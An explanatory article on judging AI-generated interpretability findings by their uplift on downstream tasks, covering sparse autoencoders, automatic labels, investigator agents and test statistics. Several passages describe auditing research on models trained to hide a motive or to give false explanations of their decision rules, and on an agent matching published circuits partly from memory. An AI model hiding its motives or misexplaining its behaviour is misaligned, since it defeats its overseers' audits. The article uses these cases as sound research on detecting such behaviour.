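# Downstream-task usefulness as a test for accepting AI-generated interpretability findings

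## What is an AI-generated interpretability finding?

Interpretability research studies what the parts of a neural network represent, what those parts do, and why the network behaves as it does. An interpretability finding is a claim about any of these. Findings range from small claims, such as that one internal signal tracks French text, to large ones, such as that a chatbot flatters its users because its training rewarded flattery. People used to make these claims by hand, one component at a time, but language models now produce them by the million, far faster than anyone can check them. One proposal is to accept a finding if it helps with a downstream task more than a simpler method would with the same data and budget. A downstream task is a job that someone can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as sorting spam from other email.

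### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, and a person can't interpret it just by reading it.

The most obvious approach is to study a network's individual units, called neurons, and see what makes each one respond. If a neuron responded only to the word "blue", and forcing its activation up or down pushed the model towards or away from blue things, we could reasonably call it the neuron for blue. Most neurons are less specific. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews many studies in which single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A popular explanation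 is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models.

Researchers therefore look at directions instead. Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, and 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a mixture of the entries in fixed proportions. Researchers measure how much of a direction an activation contains by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. They work on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions, and that adding more of a direction to the activations makes the model behave as if the concept were more present. Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation,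 since some concepts have a curved or otherwise more complicated shape.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature (some papers say "latent").

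It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a code *z*, a list with one number for each feature in the dictionary, giving the strength of that feature in *h*. Nearly all of these numbers are zero, which is what "sparse" means here. The decoder goes the other way. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results, and so produces a reconstruction *ĥ* of the original activation. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

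$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *h* and *ĥ*. The second is the sum of the strengths in the code, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over activations from a large body of text. A bigger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse.

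To illustrate the trade-off, suppose activations have only three entries, and the dictionary holds five features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). We want to encode the activation *h* = (1.2, 1.7, 0.1). One possible code uses the first three features and rebuilds *h* exactly, while another uses only feature 4, at strength 2, and gives the close approximation (1.2, 1.6, 0).

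| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1, 2 and 3 at 1.2, 1.7 and 0.1 | (1.2, 1.7, 0.1) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Feature 4 at 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Training favors the single feature when λ is 0.1 and the exact copy when λ is 0.01. So the features an SAE learns from a model depend partly on a setting the researcher chose.

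Training usually holds every direction at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce its penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths. The penalty also lowers the strength of features that are clearly present. In the toy case, a strength of 2.08 for feature 4 gives the best reconstruction, but with λ at 0.1 the loss is lowest at 2.03. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths.

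Real dictionaries are much larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with up to 262,000 features, fewer than 60 of which were active at a time.

### From a feature to a label

The SAE's loss doesn't refer to meaning, and no one labels which texts are about cooking or which are in French. Training requires only a large number of activations. This is a large part of the SAE's appeal, because it might find concepts that no researcher had thought to look for. But training produces a numbered list of directions, and someone then has to work out what each one stands for.

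In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The method needed little change to work on SAE features, and the version Paulo and colleagues built illustrates the process.

They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. Some features never fired, including about 15% of those in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B, so they could not be labelled. For each remaining feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the tokens that activated it, and listed the activation strengths underneath. They then gave the snippets to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it to describe concisely what the marked passages had in common. Its reply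 is the automatic label. They put the cost at $200 for a million features.

The label depends on the choice of snippets. Researchers had usually shown the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives specific labels that fit the strongest cases but miss many of the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths covers more cases, but sometimes produces a label so broad that it hardly narrows down what activates the feature.

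### How a label gets its score

Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of research into three steps: break the network into parts, describe each part, and test whether the description is right. The SAE does the first step and the labelling model does the second. The standard test for the third step is whether a reader who has only the label can predict when the feature will fire.

In the original form, called simulation, a second language model receives the label and some new text and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and around 0 when they are unrelated.

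Take an invented feature with the label "customers asking for their money back". The test text consists of two fragments, "Please refund my ticket" and "the tax rebate arrived", eight words in all. The feature's true activation is 6 on "refund", 4 on "rebate" and 0 on everything else. The simulating model, going by the label, guesses 8 on "refund" and 0 elsewhere, since a tax rebate does not involve a customer. The correlation comes to 0.81. That is a respectable score, although the label has missed one of the only two places where the feature fired. Had the label been "money returned to someone", the simulator might have guessed 8 and 5, and the score would have been above 0.99. (A real test uses far more text than this.)

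For comparison, OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 whose explanations scored 0.8 or better. The vast majority scored poorly.

Simulation is also expensive, because the second model must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that need only a yes-or-no answer. In detection, the scoring model is given a whole snippet and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it is given a snippet with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the right tokens are marked. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and about $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

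They also published labels for features active in an arbitrary sentence, without picking out the good ones. One label, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, for a feature in the first layer, describes proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, then lists further possibilities. It scored 0.68 and 0.56. Random guessing would score 0.5 on a balanced set of snippets, so the second label helps very little. It is harder to tell whether the label or the feature is at fault. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that the usual scores don't separate the quality of the label from the quality of the feature.

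### Findings larger than a label

A label of this kind describes what activates a feature. It doesn't describe what the feature then does, which can be different. For example, OpenAI noted that a neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. A description of a component's role is a claim about such effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple pattern in the texts that activated it, but made the model produce words related to reputation when they turned it up. They had language models write descriptions of features from the change in output, and scored each description by how much easier the altered text made it to predict that description. Other systems write descriptions of circuits, groups of components that work together to produce one behaviour.

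Newer tools describe activations directly in prose, without a dictionary of features. An activation oracle, the subject of *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It is a pair of language models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with SAEs, whose features are labelled afterwards by inspection. In a natural language autoencoder, the English description takes the place of the SAE's code.

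The autoencoder's output looks quite different from a label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the autoencoder produced several paragraphs about comic verse and a rhyme on "rabbit", which amount to a finding about the model's plan. The same paragraphs quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns readers to look for recurring themes rather than trust single claims.

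The most ambitious findings come from agents, which are language models that choose an experiment, run it, read the result and decide what to try next. Early agents, in 2024, refined descriptions of single neurons in image models by repeated testing. An investigator agent studies a whole model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had one investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, and the agent had to identify the motive that explained them all.

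Findings get harder to check as their claims get larger. A feature label can be checked by using it to predict the feature's activations on new text. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into sentences and rebuilds the activation from them. Its score compares the rebuilt activation with the original, so it doesn't measure whether the sentences are true. An agent's explanation of why a model behaves oddly has no built-in measure unless someone planted the cause and knows the answer. A test of usefulness looks most attractive for findings like these, because it can be applied in the same way to a one-line label and a ten-page audit. Whoever has a task to do is given the finding, and the test is whether they do the task better with it.

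### Probes, steering and unlearning

Three techniques for working with activations come up constantly in such tests, sometimes as the task and sometimes as the simpler method to beat.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict whether some property is present, such as a request for a refund in a message. Unlike an SAE, it needs training examples labelled for that property, but nobody has to work out afterwards what it detects.

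Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs, with a multiplier that sets the strength. The direction may be an SAE feature or the average activation on texts that show the wanted behaviour minus the average on texts that do not.

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge, such as how to make biological toxins, from a model while leaving its other abilities unchanged.

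## Why is it not enough that a finding looks right?

Researchers have easier ways to check a finding than testing whether it helps someone do a task. They can compare an agent's explanation with one that human experts have published, or score a feature's label by how well it predicts the feature's activations. But both checks accept some findings that turn out to be doubtful or useless.

### Agreement with human experts

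In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used circuits to examine the comparison with experts. Most of the components in their circuits were attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the ones with the most weight. Explaining a circuit means working out what each head contributes.

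The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper on how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to the paper, some attention heads detect the repeated name, "S-inhibition" heads turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of this kind. Two covered the Mary-and-John task, in different models, and the other four covered acronyms, comparing years, the colours of objects and the contents of boxes. The circuits had 8 to 64 components, which human researchers had grouped by role.

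The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It started with 20 example prompts and could run three main kinds of experiment. It could look at a head's attention weights, check which words the component's output favoured, or replace that output with the output from a different prompt and see how the model's prediction changed. After each round, it wrote down a few hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component before settling on an answer. Claude then grouped the components based on the agent's descriptions.

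GPT-5 compared each of the agent's explanations with all the human explanations for that circuit and picked the closest match. The agent scored a hit if this was the explanation published for that component. The agent's scores were fairly high, though it didn't consistently match the experts. But a much simpler system did about as well. In that system, Claude explained the component in a single pass from a fixed batch of experimental results and couldn't run more experiments.

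Haklay and colleagues then looked at individual cases, and some of the disagreements turned out to be the humans' fault. One paper had described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of general text, the previous token got the highest weight in only 42% of cases. (The head may be more regular on the prompts the original paper used.)

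The box task had a similar problem. Each prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one box. The original paper described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in that box and copy it to the end of the prompt. Across 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 heads gave the most weight to the correct object in fewer than half of them, and one did so in only 2%. An agent that described such a head accurately would lose marks for it.

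Some of the agreement may also have come from memory rather than analysis. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, and it listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the original paper's terms, and got some components wrong.

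Claude could also do well by guessing. When asked about the box circuit, it said every time that it did not know of a published analysis. It then worked out what such a circuit would need to do: tie each object to its box, store the pairing, find the box in the question and copy that box's object to the end. This broadly matched what the human researchers had reported. A task this small has few sensible solutions, so an agent can score well without learning anything from its experiments.

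### Was the agent only remembering?

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$\text{what the agent sees} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Suppose a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to "turnip". At α = 0.5, the agent sees about 0.45 on each word. At α = 0.7, it sees 0.27 on "Mary" and 0.63 on "turnip", and at α = 1 the real result is gone. An agent working purely from memory should do equally well at every setting.

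On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, both the agent and the single-pass system became much less accurate once the noise level α went above 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Below that level the noise made little difference, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have been relying on memory, or it may have identified the right name despite the noise, since that name would recur across prompts while the random words changed. The drop at high noise also doesn't rule out that memory helps when the evidence is good, because Claude could half remember the answer and still abandon it when every experiment contradicts it.

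The comparison with experts also didn't measure how the agent reached its answers. In one run on a name mover head, the agent wrote new prompts about companies instead of people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The single-pass system can't run that kind of check. But the judge saw only the final description and matched it to a short list, so the extra work added nothing to the agent's score. The lack of any clear gain from autonomy may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the agent.

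Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads, and checked whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five circuits, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average fell between the human and random scores on every circuit. This measure is useful for comparing groupings, but it doesn't test the descriptions, since the same groups would get the same score even if every description were wrong.

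Reading the agent's write-up carefully isn't enough either. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reruns the code behind interpretability research, and applied it to 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by humans. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one problem of coherence, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages. Stronger evidence is that the evaluator's agreement with human experts, who had reproduced the work, dropped from over 80% to about 45% when it could not run the code or could read only the final report.

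### Scores that near-random features can match

There are no published correct answers for SAE features, so researchers rely on reconstruction error and label scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried these measures on language models with random weights, which have learned no concepts for an SAE to find. In many settings, the SAEs still got label and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on the input words, so a feature can fire on one particular word and earn an accurate label without showing what the model has learned.

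Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested reconstruction on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 directions, and some directions appeared far more often than others. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth found 43%.

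Real models have no such answer key, so the test there used SAEs that could learn less. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, which largely determines what each feature responds to. A third let the directions move, but not far from their random starting points. If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, these versions should score much worse than fully trained SAEs.

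| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction that suits the data. Still, a label score of 0.90 is much less impressive next to 0.87. The same is true of the other two rows, which are closer to downstream tasks. A good score on a task doesn't show that the SAE's training helped unless something simpler does worse.

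Label scores are also hard to compare between papers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied how they produced and scored labels, across four kinds of score and two models. They found that these choices dominate the variation in scores, so the scores don't reflect stable properties of the features.

### Averages that hide the busiest features

Even with reliable scores for individual features, someone has to combine them into a score for the SAE. The usual way is to draw features at random and average their label scores. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this treats a feature that fires once in a million tokens the same as one that fires on every second token. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency. If feature *i* has label score *sᵢ* and fires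 on a fraction *fᵢ* of tokens, the two averages over *M* features are:

$$\text{plain} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad SAE, in which most features each detect one specific pair of words and a small remainder does nearly all of the reconstruction. As an invented example, suppose 9,900 features detect word pairs, each firing on one token in 100,000 with a label score of 0.95. Another 100 features each fire on half of all tokens and have a label score of 0.1. The plain average is 0.94. But on a typical token, about 50 of the uninterpretable features are active and usually none of the others, so the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.10. Anyone using this SAE to understand a particular sentence would mostly see features they couldn't interpret.

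Real SAEs show the same tendency, though less extremely. When Smith and colleagues compared several designs on Gemma 2 9B, the plain averages showed no clear pattern, but in the SAEs they broke down by frequency, the features that fired more often had worse labels. They then changed the training penalty to discourage features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, and the weighted score tended to improve. They weren't sure this was progress, because the frequent features might mean something nobody has worked out yet, and the new penalty might just split each one into several rarer features that are no easier to understand.

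### Do SAEs with better labels steer better?

If label scores did track usefulness, they would be an easy substitute for a downstream test. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this for steering in their ICLR conference paper, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE's interpretability as the average detection score of its labels.

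For the steering score, they steered the model with each of 100 labelled features per SAE while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. So a feature that makes the model repeat "cake" endlessly scores zero, even though the concept appears.

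Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This measure is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.298 means that the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was indistinguishable from zero among those with the most active features.

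Many SAE features hardly affect the model's output, and including them could have obscured a relationship between the rankings. So Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, kept the subset that steered best for each SAE, and compared the rankings again. Steering improved a lot, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The abstract says the correlation can turn negative, but this happened only in some subgroups and was never statistically significant.

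The correlation may be weak partly because of measurement noise, which pulls correlations towards zero, and van der Ben and colleagues give reason to think label scores are noisy. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. Wang and colleagues still expect readable descriptions to be useful for other work, such as filtering data. But someone choosing an SAE for steering would learn little from its label score, and would do better to try steering with it.

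### DeepMind's case for using tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. For months it judged progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and it found designs that did better. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called this a significant tactical error. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody expected it, and the team couldn't tell from a somewhat smaller error what an SAE could do. In a talk the day after it was published, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team lead Neel Nanda called the measures "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

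The team learned more when it tried using SAEs for practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. But SAEs did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. Nanda concluded that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. The team cut back its SAE research as a result, and doubts that it could have confidently made that decision from reconstruction scores.

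Google DeepMind calls these "proxy tasks" because they stand in for a larger aim that nobody can test yet, such as understanding the goals of future models. Researchers choosing one should ask whether success would convince them that they had got closer to that aim. The team also warns that people can tune a method to a task's quirks.

A proxy task can be a commercial application or a standard benchmark, but it can also be a prediction that follows from the finding and could turn out false. For example, some researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If that is right, removing the direction should make the model comply, and anyone can check this without judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

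## How is a downstream-task test run?

The result of a downstream-task test is the uplift, where the baseline is the best simple method that does without the finding:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{score with the finding} - \text{score of the baseline}$$

Suppose a shop wants to separate refund requests from its other email, and a labelling model has described one SAE feature as "customers asking for their money back". To test this finding, the shop could build a sorter that flags an email whenever the feature fires, and compare its score with that of an ordinary classifier like those used in spam filters. The difference between the two scores depends on several choices that the tester should make before seeing any results.

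### Choosing the task and the baseline

Sam Marks, in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, gives making a model more honest as an example of a downstream task. Finding the circuit behind a behaviour doesn't qualify, because only interpretability methods can do that, which leaves no ordinary methods to compare them with. Marks argues that an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. His example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Much like SAE label scores, they looked just as convincing for networks with random weights as for trained ones.

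The choice of task largely determines how strong the baseline will be. A follow-up post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, argues that standard machine learning is better than interpretability for problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. Anyone can likewise recognise a refund request by reading it, so the shop can label a few hundred emails and train a classifier. Examples of a motive that a model hides are much harder to collect, so an interpretability finding has a better chance of beating the baseline there.

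Orgad, Barez and colleagues (*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026) criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They argue that these methods should be compared with what an engineer would otherwise do, such as prompting the model or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). For example, a researcher who uses an SAE to make a model refuse more harmful requests should compare the results with those from a well-written prompt and a small fine-tuning run. Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first on any proxy task, and designing new ones only once those have failed. Researchers who follow this advice have a baseline before they become invested in a method of their own.

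Strong baselines are still easy to miss. Marks and his colleagues proposed SHIFT, a method for predicting people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender, even though gender and profession were correlated in the labelled data. They identified units in the model that seemed related to gender and switched them off. They compared SHIFT with the only other method they thought could work with that data. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training a classifier was competitive, and much simpler. He now says that a method should beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of. Because nobody can be certain of having found the best baseline, passing the test is always provisional.

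Marks calls a comparison with equal data and equal access to the model a "fair fight". He expects that collecting new biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated would have easily beaten his method in the SHIFT task, but the task's rules excluded this. Marks thinks a fair fight is enough to show that an insight is real, even on a toy problem. But the shop has no reason to follow such a rule, and it should label another thousand emails if that costs less than training an SAE.

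### Does the task leave room for improvement?

Some tasks can't reward any finding, however good it is. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking this before the test. The tester lists the possible states of the world, the actions the user can take, the score for each combination, and how common each state is. The most that evidence *v* could add is then:

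$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)]$$

Here *s* is the true state, *a* is the user's action, and *u(a, s)* is the score. The first term is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees the evidence, and the second is the best score for someone who knows only how common each state is.

A downstream task may not reveal the value of good evidence when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, an auditor might have to say whether a model's training data included toxic comments, using evidence that is correct 80% of the time. If half of all models had such data, an ideal reasoner would score 80% with the evidence and 50% without it, a gain of 30 points. If only one model in 20 had such data, always answering "no" would score 95%. Evidence pointing to toxic data would then be right only about 17% of the time, so the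 ideal reasoner would still answer "no" and gain nothing from equally accurate evidence.

Guo and colleagues applied their approach to two earlier experiments in which people judged text with help from an AI. In one, people decided whether product reviews were positive, and explanations of the AI's prediction changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The approach showed that most of the explanations contained almost no information that people had missed in their own judgements, so the researchers could have predicted the disappointing result.

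In the other experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's output raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Someone who compared the AI's highlighting only with no highlighting would have attributed all 10 points to the explanation. Tests of interpretability findings need a similar placebo, such as an equally long report about a different model.

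*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses a related control for automatic scoring. It studies models trained to have various odd behaviours, and a judge model counts how many of 100 words extracted from a model's activations relate to a given behaviour. Some words will match by accident, so each judge also scores models trained to do something else. Those scores form a noise floor, and a method's score is meaningful only if it is above that floor.

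### Measuring uplift and side effects

The tester sets aside test cases that were not used to produce the finding, choose the feature or adjust the settings. If the shop tries 50 features on the same 200 emails and keeps the best one, some of that feature's success will be luck, so the tester should report its score on new emails.

Orgad and colleagues set several criteria besides beating ordinary methods. One is generalisation, meaning that the finding should still hold when the inputs, random seed, architecture or model size changes, without having to be rediscovered. Another is specificity. The component named in the finding should explain the behaviour better than other components would, and changing it should leave unrelated behaviour alone. For example, if a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, altering it should change the tone but not the facts, and the model should do as well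 as before on standard benchmarks.

Orgad and colleagues want evidence that a finding meant for people helps those people make better or faster decisions, or rely on the model more sensibly. Barez and colleagues suggest three tasks for measuring this. Participants read an explanation and then predict what the model will do with new inputs, identify the cause of an error, or propose a fix that someone then tries. Researchers compare the participants' results with those of people who had no explanation. The choice of participants matters, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. In tests of AI auditors, an investigator agent takes the place of the human reader.

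The tester also sets the pass mark in advance, because otherwise someone who wants the finding to pass can try different measures and settings until it does. The shop might require an uplift of at least 2 points and, if the method changes the model, a loss of no more than 1 point on a general benchmark.

### Would better questions have been enough?

Suppose a bank's model turns down loans because of the applicant's postcode. One auditor discovers this with a white-box tool, which reads the model's internals, and a second auditor without the tool fails. This doesn't show that the tool was needed, because the second auditor might have found the reason by asking the model why it turned people down. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool can appear to reveal something that better questioning alone would have found.

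They address this by controlling what questioning can reveal. They trained small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain themselves. Every auditing agent saw the same ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Agents with a tool also got its output for those ten decisions, so they could not ask better questions. On the truthful models, prompting for an explanation did at least as well as any white-box tool.

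Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

*D* is the record of questions and answers, *V* is any explanation the auditor got by asking, and *W* is the tool's output. *X* is a new input, and *Y* is the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Acc* is the best accuracy any predictor of *Y* could achieve, given *X* and the items in brackets. *I* is the conditional mutual information, which is how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. Its unit here is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats.

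If the tool provides 0.02 nats, the gain in accuracy is at most √(0.02 / 2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Suppose the answer is 50–50 given the record and the explanation, and the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The output then provides about 0.02 nats, and the best achievable accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, which reaches the limit.

The proof uses the same reasoning. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy can't rise by more than the average amount the tool changes the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality then bounds that average change in terms of the information in the tool's output.

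A tool can also provide information without improving accuracy. If "yes" has a probability of 90%, and the tool moves it to 95% or 85% equally often, the best prediction is still "yes" every time, so the gain in accuracy is zero. The tool has provided about 0.014 nats of information, for which the formula allows a gain of up to 8.5 percentage points.

In a real audit, nobody knows the value of *I*, so the bound is mainly useful for designing tests. It also assumes an ideal predictor, whereas real auditors overlook things. If a tool draws attention to a pattern that was already in the record, an auditor may improve even though *I* is zero, but rereading the record might have helped as much with less effort.

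### How many runs does a test need?

Suppose an investigator agent identifies a hidden behaviour in 35 of 100 runs without a tool and 41 of 100 runs with it. Six points looks like a useful gain. But even if the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{100}} \approx 0.069$$

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −7 to +19 points, so the result doesn't rule out that the tool makes the agent worse.

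Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of runs that a comparison needs. For two separate sets of independent runs, it reduces to:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For success rates of 35% and 41%, *n* is about 1,020 runs with the tool and as many without. With 100 runs each, the power is only about 14%, and the tool would have to raise the success rate by around 19 percentage points for the test to detect the difference reliably.

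Repeated runs on the same model are not independent, which makes the requirement harder to meet. If an agent makes 100 attempts on each of ten models, and always succeeds on some models and always fails on the others, the tester has ten independent observations rather than 1,000. Miller found a milder version of this problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions.

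Repeating questions removes some of the randomness in each model's score, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question six times cuts the variance by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond a few repeats, adding models is better. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 models and calculated their confidence intervals across models.

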